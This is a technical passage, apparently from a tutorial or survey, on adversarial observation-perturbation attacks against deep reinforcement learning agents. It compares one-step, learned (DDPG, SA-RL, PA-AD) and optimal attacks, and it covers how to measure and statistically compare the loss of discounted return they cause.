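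### When the two attacks coincide

The worst-action attack is optimal if the actions it chooses still have the lowest Q-values when Q-values are computed for an attack that continues in later steps. One more round of policy iteration checks this exactly.

The Q-values may be badly wrong as long as they rank the actions correctly, as happens in a three-state task that Zhang and colleagues devised. The victim can stay in its current state or move to the next one in a loop. It earns 1 for leaving the first state, or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. A victim that always makes the right choice gets a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. The attacker can show any state in place of any other, so it can induce the wrong choice every time and reduce the return to 0.

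The worst-action attack makes the victim choose wrongly at every step, so it leaves a return of 0, the same as the optimal attack. Judged by the Q-values without attack, the loss would be only 1, since each wrong choice has a value of 99 and each right one has a value of 100.

The ranking is also reliable when the victim's actions do not affect later states, since the attacker then has nothing to plan for, or when later attacks would reduce the return by the same amount whichever action the attacker induces now. It fails when a harmless-looking action leads to a state like C. This can happen even with only two actions, because the attacker's best choice may be to leave the victim's preferred action unchanged for now.

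Sun and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove that the best-action attack can miss the optimum even when the attacker solves its objective exactly. Their proof leaves the rewards as symbols, but this example uses numbers. In the first state, action 1 leads to a second state and action 2 ends the episode with a reward of 5. In the second state, action 1 gives a reward of 10 and action 2 gives none. The victim takes action 1 with probability 0.6 in the first state and 0.7 in the second. The attacker can shift these probabilities by up to 0.2 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. Rewards are not discounted.

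Without an attack, the second state has a value of 7 and the victim's return is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2. The best-action attack makes action 1 less likely in both states. This lowers the second state's value to 4, but also steers the victim away from it, towards the reward of 5, so the return is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6. The optimal attack makes action 1 more likely in the first state and less likely in the second, which reduces the return to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2. The worst-action attack also gives a return of 4.6, because with two actions it changes the policy in the same way as the best-action attack.

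If the action-difference attack measures distance by how much probability moves, raising the probability of action 1 counts as much as lowering it. One exact solution of its objective raises this probability in both states, which increases the victim's return from 6.2 to 9. An attack can raise the return only if the victim's policy is suboptimal for its task, because an attacked victim is in effect following another policy, and no policy has a higher return than an optimal one.

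Sun and colleagues give similar proofs for four objectives: the best-action attack, the action-difference attack, and two versions of the worst-action attack, one maximising the probability of the worst action and the other minimising the average Q-value. They prove that none of the exact solutions for the best-action attack is optimal in their example, but for the other three objectives they claim only that at least one exact solution is not optimal.

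The weaker claim can depend on how a tie is broken. Suppose a single decision offers rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and the attacker can move 0.1 of probability to the worst action. Moving it from the first action lowers the victim's expected reward by 1, and moving it from the second lowers it by 0.6, but an objective based only on the worst action's probability has the same value in both cases. An attacker using that objective still causes the largest possible loss if it breaks the tie by taking the probability from the first action.

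The construction for the best-action attack works for nearly any victim, because the rewards can depend on the victim's probabilities. This also limits what the proofs imply in practice, since they show only that the one-step objectives fail in some tasks designed to make them fail.

### Two gridworlds

Russo and Proutiere tested the attacks on a 6 × 6 grid. The victim receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the attacker may report a cell one step away from the victim's true position. For the best-action and worst-action attacks, they searched every allowed observation instead of following a gradient, so any difference in damage comes from the attacks' objectives.

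They published the undiscounted value of every cell, which is −∞ wherever the attack keeps the victim from ever reaching a corner. Discounting these values at γ = 0.99 makes an endless episode worth −100. The victim starts in a random cell other than the two goals, so its average return is the mean of the discounted values over those cells. The average return without attack assumes that the victim takes a shortest path.

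| Attack | Starting cells, out of 34, from which the victim never arrives | Average return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3.2 |
| Best-action | 10 | −32.4 |
| Worst-action | 26 | −77.1 |
| Optimal | 27 | −79.9 |

Russo and Proutiere use the grid to illustrate why gradient-based attacks are suboptimal. The worst-action attack does fall short of the optimal attack, but only in one cell, from which the victim still reaches a corner in five steps. Averaged over the grid, the worst-action attack causes 96% of the optimal attack's loss. Planning adds little here because every step carries the same penalty and no region is especially dangerous, so moving the victim away from the corner now is nearly always best in the long run too.

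The best-action attack causes only 38% of the loss that the optimal attack causes. In most cells the victim has two equally short routes, so preventing its preferred move may leave it with another that is just as good. In this grid, the choice between the two one-step objectives affects the loss far more than planning does.

The grid in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues does contain traps. The victim loses 1 each time it hits a trap and earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode. The attacker can again shift the reported position by one cell. Without an attack, the victim goes straight to the target. The optimal attack repeatedly leads it back to a trap, and the paper reports a reward of −∞. That figure must be undiscounted, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, hitting a trap at every step would give a return of only −10.

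They did not run a one-step attack on this grid, so the result cannot show how much of the damage depends on planning. They built it to show that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. The victim's policy is an exact table computed by policy iteration, so there is no irregular function for a gradient to exploit. The policy is optimal for a victim that knows its position, but it fails under attack because neighbouring cells require different moves. A smoother network would not remove this weakness unless it also changed which moves the victim makes.

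### How far exact computation reaches

McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size. Their method covers attacks on the true state, the action and the reward as well as on observations, so it splits each step into four parts, and the attacker makes a decision in each. The attacker receives its reward only in the fourth part, so they discount each part by γ^(1/4), which multiplies to γ over a full step. If the attacker has only one choice in each of the three parts that don't involve observations, it can change only observations.

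Their demonstration uses a 10 × 10 grid with lava. Over 20 steps, the victim earns 1 for each step on which it enters or stays in the far corner and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so an unattacked victim scores 3. The attacker can tamper only while the victim is in one of two unmonitored regions, but can show it anything there. The optimal observation attack lowers the victim's score to −100, equivalent to entering lava five times. An attacker that directly replaces the victim's actions lowers it to −160. They compared neither attack with a one-step attack.

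When episodes have a fixed length, as they do here, the attacker's best choice may depend on how many steps remain, so the state has to include that number. In the earlier example, inducing c is a mistake if the episode will end before the fall.

The method needs a larger change if the victim has memory, because the victim's next action then depends on the false observations it has already seen, and the true state alone no longer determines the effect of a new one. McMahan and colleagues add the victim's recent history to the attacker's state. The computation stays polynomial in the size of a table that lists the victim's response to every history, but that table grows quickly. On a grid of 36 cells, a victim that uses its last four observations has about 1.7 million possible histories. A DRQN victim's memory is a list of continuous numbers, so no finite table describes it exactly. In Russo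 and Proutiere's experiments, the attacker's network received only the environment's state, so even perfect training might not have produced an optimal attack against their DRQN victims.

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can also be impractical, because that number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. MountainCar has two coordinates, position and speed, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 states, and an ordinary computer can solve the resulting approximation. Dividing LunarLander's eight coordinates the same way gives 10¹⁶ states. For an 84 × 84 image with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible observations has about 17,000 digits.

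## Training an attack by reinforcement learning in larger tasks

When a task has too many states to list, an attacker can still run the victim many times and learn which false observations reduce its return the most. The attack MDP is an ordinary MDP, so in principle any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. The difficulty is that the attacker has so many actions to choose from. A Pong agent chooses from a handful of moves, but its attacker chooses an entire 84 × 84 image. Even if the attacker can only leave each pixel unchanged or shift it one shade of grey up or down, there are 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images.

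The attacker has too many possible actions to use DQN, whose network needs a separate output for each one. Russo and Proutiere also rule out algorithms that learn a probability distribution over actions, because no network can store a probability for each of so many. But an attacker can describe each coordinate of the perturbation with a normal distribution, which needs only a mean and a variance, and PPO can train such an attacker. The methods below either treat the perturbation as a list of continuous numbers or give the attacker fewer choices.

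### The DDPG attacker

Russo and Proutiere train an actor network that takes the true state s and outputs a vector x, with one number for each state coordinate. The network has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and its output function keeps every number between −1 and 1. During training, the attacker adds random noise e to x so that it tries new perturbations. A fixed final layer, the projection, then shrinks the sum to fit the budget:

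δ = min(1, ε/‖x + e‖) (x + e), and ŝ = s + δ.

The attacker adds the noise before the projection, so even its random trials stay within ε. On MountainCar, the noise in each coordinate starts between −0.5 and 0.5, while ε is 0.05, so nearly every early perturbation has length ε and a roughly random direction. The noise shrinks to at most 0.001 by step 28,000 of 40,000, and the attacker then mostly refines what it has already found.

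A critic network takes the true state and the false observation and estimates W(s, ŝ), the attacker's discounted return from showing ŝ in s. Training repeats these steps:

1. The attacker shows ŝ, receives its reward r̄ (the negative of the victim's), sees the next state s′, and stores (s, ŝ, r̄, s′) in a replay buffer.
2. It draws a random batch of stored steps. On MountainCar, the batch holds 164 of the most recent 15,000.
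3. For each one it computes the target y = r̄ + γW′(s′, χ′(s′)), where W′ and χ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor, and adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (y − W(s, ŝ))².
4. It adjusts the actor's weights along ∇W(s, ŝ) · ∇χ(s), where the first gradient is with respect to ŝ = χ(s) and the second with respect to the weights. This raises the critic's estimate for the perturbations the actor produces.
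5. It moves the weights of both copies a small fraction of the way towards the current ones, 0.1% in three of the four control tasks and 1% in Cartpole.

So this learned attack also follows gradients, but they come from the attacker's own critic, and the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. The replay buffer lets the attacker learn from the same step many times, which helps explain how 40,000 to 60,000 steps could be enough in tasks with two to eight state coordinates.

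DQN victims are difficult for this method because their action changes only when ŝ crosses a boundary between two actions. The true W is therefore flat on either side of the boundary and jumps at it, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. The actor gets a useful direction only because the critic smooths out the jump, and the critic can learn where the jump is only from trials on both sides. If random perturbations of length ε rarely change the victim's action, the critic's estimates for them differ little and give the actor almost no useful gradient.

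An attacker with access to the victim's network can use a variant that trains the critic on the victim's action instead of the false observation. This relies on the relation derived earlier for deterministic victims, W(s, ŝ; χ) = −Q(s, π(ŝ); χ). The attacker stores the action a that the victim took, and the critic minimises

[r + γQ(s′, π(χ(s′))) − Q(s, a)]².

The actor then follows the gradient −∇Q(s, a) · ∇π(ŝ) · ∇χ(s), which is backpropagated through the critic, the victim and the attacker's network. The critic is easier to train when actions have far fewer dimensions than states.

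This variant closely resembles the worst-action attack for continuous actions, but its critic learns from attacked episodes, with a training target that assumes the attack continues at the next step. The critic therefore estimates the Q-values that the ordinary worst-action attack lacks. The variant also trains a network to produce perturbations, so it doesn't need a new gradient search at every step. It works directly only on victims with continuous actions, because a DQN victim's choice of the highest Q-value has no useful gradient. Russo and Proutiere's published network diagram shows a critic that takes the false observation as input, so their comparisons apparently used the basic version.

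They trained each attacker only at ε = 0.05. For other budgets, they kept the trained network and changed the ε in the projection. If x is longer than both budgets, this rescales the same perturbation. But a larger budget may let the attacker induce actions it never induced in training, and the network could not have learned what those actions lead to. Retraining at each ε could therefore reveal larger losses.

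### Exploring with the victim's gradient

Russo and Proutiere suggest that an attacker who has the victim's network should use it to choose better trials. On some steps, the attacker replaces the random noise e with

e′ = (1 − ω)e + ω g(−∇J).

Here J = −log π(a_min | s), where a_min is the victim's least likely action, and g rescales the gradient to a standard size. Following −∇J makes that action more likely. For a DQN victim with softmax probabilities, the least likely action also has the lowest Q-value, so the guided trials use the same direction as the worst-action attack.

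The weight ω is the gap between the victim's largest and smallest action probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then ω = 0.88 and the trial mostly follows the gradient. If they are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then ω = 0.03 and the trial is almost entirely random. A well-trained victim usually gives one action a much higher probability than the others in states where a mistake would greatly reduce its return, so the attacker concentrates its guided trials in those states.

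The attacker still needs uniform random noise on most steps. Gradients from the unattacked victim don't account for later attacks, so in the earlier example with states A and C they always point towards b. An attacker that followed only these gradients would never induce c or discover the fall that follows. Russo and Proutiere warn of this bias, so in their test the attacker used guided noise on a random 35% of steps and uniform noise on the rest.

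They tested the idea only on MountainCar, at ε = 0.05. The victim's average undiscounted reward was −103.4 without an attack, −163.2 under an attacker trained with uniform noise and −173.6 under one trained with guided noise. Guidance increased the loss of reward by about 17%, though they say the gain depends heavily on the settings. One is the softmax temperature, which determines how confident a DQN victim appears and therefore how large ω is. The averages cover 500 episodes from five seeds, but it is unclear whether training was repeated for each seed, so some of the gain may be due to chance in training.

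### Attacking a few features instead of pixels

For Pong, Russo and Proutiere gave the attacker far fewer options. An edge-detecting filter reduces the image to four numbers: the vertical positions of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball. At each step the attacker may change one of these numbers by one pixel, for example by drawing a paddle slightly too high. That leaves eight possible changes, few enough for DQN. They trained this attacker for up to 2 million steps, and after 500 episodes the victim's score was close to the lowest possible.

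In theory, using features does not weaken the attack if every state corresponds to exactly one set of features and every allowed observation to an allowed change in those features. Neither condition quite holds in Pong. The four positions do not show which way the ball is moving, so the attacker lacks information that affects what happens next. The eight shifts are a tiny fraction of the images equally close to the true one. Even a perfect solution would only be the best attack among those that move one object by one pixel, and other perturbations of the same size might do more damage.

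The size of this attack also depends strongly on the norm used to measure it. Russo and Proutiere put it at ε = 0.013, because most of the image stays the same. But a pixel at the edge of a moved paddle changes from the background's brightness to the paddle's, which would exceed a small per-pixel limit. They also note that their attack alters one of the four frames the victim sees, while Huang and colleagues' attack alters all four. Because the two attacks face different constraints, their results are not directly comparable.

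Sun and colleagues object that choosing features takes expert knowledge, which may be hard to obtain. Pong is easy to describe in a few numbers because it has three moving objects on a plain background, but a street scene from a car's camera would be much harder to describe that way.

### SA-RL: the victim as part of the environment

Zhang and colleagues kept the full perturbation and trained the attacker with PPO. Sun and colleagues later named this method SA-RL. The attacker's network outputs a probability distribution over perturbations. At each step the attacker samples a perturbation Δ, adds it to the true state s, and clips every coordinate to within ε of its true value. The victim acts on the result, and the attacker records s, Δ, the negative of the victim's reward, and the next state. Clipping rules out forbidden observations, so the attacker uses no trials on them and doesn't need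 the large penalty that the exact formulation gives them.

After collecting a batch of steps, PPO makes a perturbation more likely if the attacker's return after it was higher than a value network had predicted, and less likely if it was lower. This requires the gradient of the attacker's own probabilities but nothing from inside the victim. PPO can even learn to attack a victim whose action jumps suddenly, because it never differentiates the reward with respect to the observation. Its drawback is that it discards each batch after one round of updates, whereas DDPG can reuse old steps.

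The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. When the victim has an LSTM, a recurrent network that gives it memory, Zhang and colleagues give the attacker one too. The attacker can then keep track of what it has shown the victim, unlike Russo and Proutiere's attackers of DRQN victims.

An SA-RL result usually comes from a large search over training settings. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those used in the original training, whether the rates fell over time, and how strongly the algorithm rewarded the attacker for keeping its choices random. They trained 100 to 200 attackers for each victim and reported the one that left the victim with the lowest reward.

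### PA-AD: choosing what the victim should do

A false observation matters only through the action it induces, so choosing actions is a far smaller problem for an attacker than choosing pixels. Sun and colleagues built PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) on this idea. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. An "actor" then uses gradients through the victim to search for an observation within ε that produces the change. The actor has no network of its own to train.

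For a deterministic victim with a finite list of actions, the director names a target action â. The actor's problem is to

maximise π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ) over every ŝ within ε of s,

where the inner maximum runs over all actions other than â. The victim takes â if the result is positive. If it is negative, the victim takes some other action and the director learns from what follows. In this way the director finds out which requests the actor can fulfil as well as which actions are harmful. For a victim with continuous actions, the actor instead minimises the distance between π(ŝ) and the target.

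If the victim samples its actions, the director chooses a direction d with one number for each action. The numbers sum to zero because the victim's probabilities must still sum to one. With three actions, d = (−1, 0, 1) means moving probability from the first action to the third. Among the observations that change the victim's probabilities in exactly the direction d, the actor picks the one that changes them most.

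The outermost-boundary theorem is why the actor should always push as far as it can. Among the policies that the attacker could make the victim follow, a policy is on the outermost boundary if, in every state, none of the others lies further from the original policy in the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack produces a policy on this boundary.

The proof depends on how the victim's value changes when the attacker alters its behaviour in a single state s. Let α be the fraction of the way that the attacker pushes the action probabilities there. Let u be the victim's expected discounted reward from one visit to s until the next, and let w be the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps between the visits. Then

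V(s) = u + wV(s), so V(s) = u/(1 − w).

Both u and w are averages over the action taken in s, so they change linearly with α. Their ratio has a positive denominator, so it only rises, only falls or stays constant as α increases. At least one of the two extremes, pushing all the way or not pushing at all, is therefore as good for the attacker as pushing partway. The attacker can apply this to each state in turn to move an optimal attack to the boundary without weakening it.

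The published definition of the boundary does not account for states where every possible change would help the victim, so the attacker should show the true observation. The algorithm still covers this case, because the director can choose a direction in which no change is possible, and the actor then leaves the observation unchanged.

The largest possible change is not always the most harmful. If an attacker could move 0.3 of probability towards a good action or 0.2 towards a bad one, PA-AD's director would still have to learn to choose the bad one. The theorem guarantees only that it can then use the whole 0.2.

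Sun and colleagues conclude that PA-AD's formulation is optimal, meaning that in a finite task, a perfect director working with a perfect actor produces an optimal attack for any victim and any ε. The guarantee does not cover a director trained for a limited number of steps, or the approximations in the actor.

For a victim that samples its actions, the actor's exact problem is hard to solve, so it instead maximises

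‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ + λ cos(π(ŝ) − π(s), d),

where the cosine is 1 if the change points exactly along d. With λ = 1, a change of length 0.5 and cosine 0.6 scores 1.1, while a change of length 0.05 in exactly the right direction scores 1.05. The actor would choose the larger change even though it points 53 degrees away from the request. In tests on two Atari games and two simulated robots, values of λ from 0.2 to 5 made little difference to the damage. The director learns from whatever the actor actually does, so it can probably compensate for some of these errors.

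The actor also takes only one sign step, which moves nearly every coordinate by the full ε. Suppose the state is a single number x, the victim's action is 2x, and ε = 0.1. The attacker could shift the action by any amount up to 0.2 in either direction, but a sign step always shifts it by exactly 0.2. If the director specifies a shift of 0.05, the actor produces a shift of 0.2. Sun and colleagues use a single step for speed and suggest projected gradient descent as a stronger alternative. They argue that such errors matter less than the difficulty of exploring a huge set of perturbations, and report that the approximate version still found the optimal attack in three small example tasks.

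Pushing as far as possible also helps early in training. An untrained director chooses poor directions, but the actor already changes the victim's behaviour a lot, much as the action-difference attack does. An untrained SA-RL attacker does little more than add random noise. In Sun and colleagues' learning curves for Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, PA-AD greatly reduced the victim's reward from the start, while SA-RL had little effect at first.

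### Learning a bad policy first

A simpler method separates the two problems completely. The attacker first trains an ordinary agent on the victim's task with every reward negated, so that it learns to collect as little of the original reward as possible. This agent acts on the environment directly, without the victim and without any limit ε. Then, at each step of the attack, the attacker uses gradients through the victim to find an observation that makes the victim take the action this agent would take.

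The first stage has the same small set of actions as the original task, and the attacker can reuse the resulting bad policy against many victims and budgets. If the attacker can make the victim copy this policy in every state the victim reaches, the return is as low as the task allows, so the attack is optimal.

The two-stage attack can fail when the attacker cannot always make the victim take the action it wants. In the example with states A and C, a bad policy takes c and then "fall". Suppose no observation within ε can make the victim choose "fall". The two-stage attacker still induces c, the victim then acts safely in C, and the victim's return is 8.7. Inducing b would have given a return of 5. PA-AD's director trains on the victim's actual responses, so it can learn that trying to induce "fall" fails and switch to b.

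The method also has the tie-breaking problem described earlier when the victim samples its actions, because raising the probability of the target action does not determine which other actions become less likely.

### Access, samples and run time

All these attackers need the true state at each step and the rewards, and they train in the environment or a copy of it. They differ in what they need from the victim and in what they learn to choose.

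| Method | Access to the victim | What the attacker learns to choose | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG attacker (Russo and Proutiere) | Run it; its network for the variant and for guided exploration | A perturbation | 40,000 to 60,000 steps in control tasks |
| Feature attack (Russo and Proutiere) | Run it | One of eight shifts in Pong | 2 million steps |
| SA-RL (Zhang and colleagues) | Run it | A perturbation | 2 million steps for three robots, 5 million for Ant, in Sun and colleagues' timing test |
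| PA-AD (Sun and colleagues) | Run it and compute gradients through it | A target action or direction | The same as SA-RL in that test |
| Two-stage method | None in the first stage, gradients in the second | The victim's action | Depends on the task |

The tasks differ too much for the step counts to rank the methods. The timing test is a fairer comparison, because both attackers ran for the same number of steps on the same type of graphics card. An SA-RL run took 1.92 hours on Walker2d and 4.88 hours on Ant, while a PA-AD run took 1.46 and 3.76 hours. PA-AD took about 20% to 24% less time on the three robots with figures for both methods. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its network's smaller output, which saves more time than the extra gradient step through the victim adds. They expect the advantage to disappear when states have no more coordinates than actions.

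SA-RL and PA-AD differ much more in how many runs they need to find a good attacker. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of attacker on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings. The unattacked victim earned about 4,470. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced this to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About 10% of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000.

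A random sample of 100 of those SA-RL settings would have had a 46% chance of including the one that worked. A random sample of ten PA-AD settings would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one that left the agent with less than 2,000. At the average times above, the full search took about 415 hours of computation for SA-RL and 315 for PA-AD.

This advantage depends on access to the victim's network. Developers testing their own agent have that access, but an outsider may not. Sun and colleagues suggest that an outsider could run PA-AD on a substitute agent and transfer the perturbations, but the guarantee of optimality would no longer hold. SA-RL and the basic DDPG attacker can train directly on a victim without access to its network.

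### Signs of an undertrained attack

SA-RL and PA-AD both have optimal formulations, so if training always found the optimum, they would leave the same victim with the same expected return. In Sun and colleagues' tests on four simulated robots, PA-AD left the victim with less reward on three and SA-RL on the fourth. Unless these differences are due to sampling error, at least one attack fell short of the optimum on each robot, and both may have.

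The training curve often shows that an attack is unfinished. If the victim's return is still falling when training stops, a longer run would probably do more damage. The attacker should measure this return with exploration noise switched off, since the noise can hide an effective attack. In Pong, a flat curve near the minimum score means that the attack has little left to gain. A flat curve near the unattacked score may mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker never found a useful perturbation.

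SA-RL's results on Atari show that such a curve can be misleading. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for 5 million frames against DQN victims, and on most games it did about as much damage as random noise. The victims were not robust, because PA-AD, trained for the same number of frames with the same ε, greatly reduced their scores.

Another sign is wide variation between attackers that differ only in their random seed. If one run halves the victim's return and four others barely change it, the successful run depended on what it happened to find while exploring, and a sixth might do even better. Similar results from every seed are more reassuring, though all the runs could have missed the same stronger attack. Russo and Proutiere trained one attacker for each control task, so their results don't show this variation.

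The clearest evidence that a learned attack is not optimal is a gradient-based attack that does more damage with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 victims, and on five of them Robust Sarsa left a lower reward than their learned attack. Most of these gaps were small relative to the variation between episodes. The most convincing case was a Walker2d victim trained to resist attacks, which kept a reward of 3,663 under the learned attack and 3,239 under Robust Sarsa. The learned result was the best of 100 to 200 attackers, so even a large search did not find the most damaging attack.

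If a learned attack does less damage at a larger ε than at a smaller one, it also needs more training at the larger ε, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller ε is still allowed.

An attacker who sees any of these signs can train for longer, use more seeds or search more settings. Until then, the strongest attack of any kind gives the best estimate of the optimal loss, which can only be higher, apart from sampling error. Even if the learned attack passes every check, all the attackers may have missed a rare sequence of false observations. On MountainCar, the grid approximation described earlier could settle whether this happened, but Russo and Proutiere compared their learned attack there only with a gradient-based one.

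## Measuring the loss of discounted return over episodes and seeds

Experimenters compare two attackers by subtracting one average return from the other. The difference can vary greatly with how they discount rewards and how many victims, attackers and episodes they average over.

### Absolute and percentage loss

Let V₀ be the victim's average discounted return over its random starting states when nobody interferes, and V_χ its average under the attack χ. The absolute return loss is

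L = V₀ − V_χ,

and the percentage loss is 100 × L/|V₀|.

Neither average is known exactly, so the experimenter estimates both from test episodes. With M victims, N seeds for each victim and K episodes for each seed, the estimate of L is

L̂ = (1/MNK) Σ (G₀ − G_χ),

where G₀ and G_χ are the discounted returns of one episode without and with the attack, and the sum runs over every victim, seed and episode. In their main comparison, Russo and Proutiere used three DQN victims, ten seeds and 30 episodes, which makes 900 episodes for each attack. On the two tasks with continuous actions they ran the gradient-based attack for only ten episodes per seed. That doesn't bias its average, but it makes the chance error up to 1.7 times as large.

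The denominator of the percentage is an absolute value because some tasks have only negative rewards. On MountainCar, a return that falls from −103.4 to −163.2 has dropped by 59.8, and dividing by −103.4 would make this loss look like a gain of 58%.

A baseline near zero is a worse problem, and discounting can produce one even when the plain sum of rewards is well above zero. Suppose a spacecraft receives a reward of 100 for landing after 300 decisions and small penalties for using fuel on the way. At γ = 0.99, the landing is worth only 4.9 at the start of the episode. If the discounted fuel penalties total 2.9, the baseline is 2, and an attack that lowers the return by 4 causes a loss of 200%. Slightly smaller fuel penalties would change that percentage a lot, even if the attack still lowered the return by 4.

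Percentage losses also depend on where the task's designer set the zero point of the reward. In a task that always lasts 100 steps, adding 10 to every reward leaves the best policy and the absolute loss from any attack unchanged. But an attack that lowered the undiscounted return from 100 to 80 now lowers it from 1,100 to 1,080, so the percentage loss falls from 20% to 1.8%.

Averaging percentages over victims can also mislead. If two victims have baselines of 100 and 10 and each loses 9, the percentages average 49.5%, while the average loss divided by the average baseline is 16.4%. The second figure is steadier because a single victim with a low baseline cannot dominate it. The absolute loss avoids all these problems within one task and should appear beside any percentage.

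For comparisons across tasks, a better denominator is the largest loss the task allows, V₀ − V_min, where V_min is the lowest possible return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar rescaling for Atari scores, which usually sets a random player to 0 and an average human to 1. For attacks, 0 would mean no damage and 1 the worst possible outcome. V_min is easy to find when every step gives the same negative reward and episodes have a maximum length, but harder to find otherwise.

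### What both attackers must share

The two attackers need the same budget in the same norm. Russo and Proutiere did this, giving the gradient-based attack whatever norm the learned attack used. The choice of norm matters even with eight state coordinates, as in LunarLander, where a limit of 0.05 on each coordinate allows a perturbation 2.8 times as long as a Euclidean budget of 0.05.

The attacks also need to be compared on the same victims, since two agents trained by the same algorithm to similar scores can differ in how easily an attacker misleads them. A gradient-based attacker normally computes a fresh gradient from each victim it attacks, but Russo and Proutiere trained each learned attacker against one victim and then tested it on all three. Their average over victims therefore partly measures how well the learned attack transfers. An experimenter should report the loss on the victim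 used in training separately from the loss on the others.

Some starting states are easier than others. Without any attack, the MountainCar victim took between 82 and 115 frames to finish. An attacker that happened to get more of the slow starts would appear to do more damage. Russo and Proutiere's test settings also list ten random initial steps, which should be identical for both attackers and the unattacked baseline.

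### What discounting does to the MountainCar result

In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The victim earns −1 per frame until it reaches the top, and the episode stops after 200 frames. Russo and Proutiere published the following undiscounted rewards for ε = 0.05 in the Euclidean norm, from five seeds of 100 episodes per column. The last column shows results for the attacker that used the victim's gradient to guide its exploration.

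| | No attack | Gradient-based attack | Learned attack | Learned attack, guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −103.4 | −134.6 | −163.2 | −173.6 |
| Standard deviation | 9.19 | 33.12 | 34.95 | 29.97 |
| Best episode | −82 | −81 | −81 | −85 |
| Worst episode | −115 | −200 | −200 | −200 |

These are undiscounted sums, but the attackers trained with γ = 0.99. Since every frame gives a reward of −1, an episode's length determines its discounted return, and the means above can be converted. The conversion depends on whether γ applies once per frame or once per decision, because the victim chooses an action only every four frames.

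If γ applies per decision, each decision costs 4, and an episode of T frames has a return of −400(1 − 0.99^(T/4)). If it applies per frame, the return is −100(1 − 0.99^T). Putting the mean lengths into these formulas gives:

| Measure | Return without attack | Loss, gradient-based | Loss, learned | Loss, learned with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −103.4 | 30% | 58% | 68% |
| γ applied per decision | −91.5 | 25% | 47% | 55% |
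| γ applied per frame | −64.6 | 15% | 25% | 28% |

The learned attack's loss is 58%, 47% or 25% for the same behaviour, depending on whether and how rewards are discounted. The order of the attacks stays the same, but the learned attack's advantage shrinks, from 1.9 times the gradient-based attack's loss in the plain sum to 1.7 times when γ applies per frame. Both attacks work by delaying the car, and with discounting, each further frame of delay reduces the return by less than the one before.

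The discounted figures were calculated from mean episode lengths rather than measured. Episodes of varying length have a slightly higher average discounted return than episodes that all have the mean length. Correcting for this with the published standard deviations lowers the learned attack's losses from 47% to about 46% and from 25% to about 23%.

Russo and Proutiere do not specify which convention they used for their discounted percentages, and it can't be inferred from the numbers. For the DQN victim that the attacker trained on, they report losses of 14.5% for the gradient-based attack and 49.9% for the learned one. The 14.5% fits the per-frame row, and the 49.9% is close to the per-decision row. No single row fits both, so these figures probably come from a different set of runs.

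The 200-frame limit also understates the loss, because it cuts off the worst episodes. An attack that keeps the car in the valley forever scores the same as one that delays it to frame 200. All three attacks in the table reached the limit at least once. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this limit to the OpenAI Gym version of the task and note that agents in earlier versions could run for thousands of steps in their first episode. They trained the same learning algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps and found that short limits hide much of the variance and make average performance look better than it is.

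The limit caps the possible loss at 93% in the plain sum, 73% with γ per decision and 34% with γ per frame. The learned attack caused losses of 58%, 47% and 25%, which are 62%, 65% and 73% of those caps. The shares are much closer together than the raw losses, which is a good argument for dividing by the largest possible loss where it is known.

### When discounting changes the ranking

As the earlier example with states A and C showed, discounting can favour a small immediate loss over a larger one much later. The discounted and undiscounted measures can also rank attacks differently in a task like MountainCar, where a longer episode is always worse on both, because discounting favours an attack that reliably causes a moderate delay over one that sometimes causes a long delay. Suppose one attack makes every episode last 150 frames, while another makes half of them last 110 and the other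 half 200. The second has the longer average, 155 frames, but with γ applied per frame, the first leaves an average return of −77.9 and the second −76.7, so the first does more damage by discounted return.

Patterson and colleagues advise against discounting a score just because the agent discounts its rewards. If the task itself has no discount, they treat γ as an internal setting of the agent and would measure the undiscounted sum of rewards. This is sound advice for ranking agents, but a learned attack should still be scored at the γ used to train it. It is sensible to report the discounted loss first, with the undiscounted loss beside it, and to state whether γ applies per frame or per decision.

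### How certain the MountainCar gaps are

The learned attack left the victim with 28.6 points less than the gradient-based attack. If all 500 episodes in each column are independent, the standard error of that gap is

√(33.12²/500 + 34.95²/500) = 2.2,

so the gap is 13 times its standard error. The same calculation for the 10.4 points between the two exploration methods gives a standard error of 2.1, and a 95% interval from about 6 to 14.

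Episodes that share a seed may not be independent. If any two of them have a correlation ρ, the average of K such episodes has a variance of

(σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With K = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor on the right is 10.9. The 500 episodes then carry only as much information as 46 independent ones, and every standard error grows by a factor of 3.3.

The standard error of the 28.6-point gap rises to about 7.1. With five seeds per method, the usual t interval extends 2.31 standard errors each way, from about 12 to 45, so the learned attack is still clearly ahead. The interval for the gap between the exploration methods is now −5 to 26, so the data no longer show which method is better.

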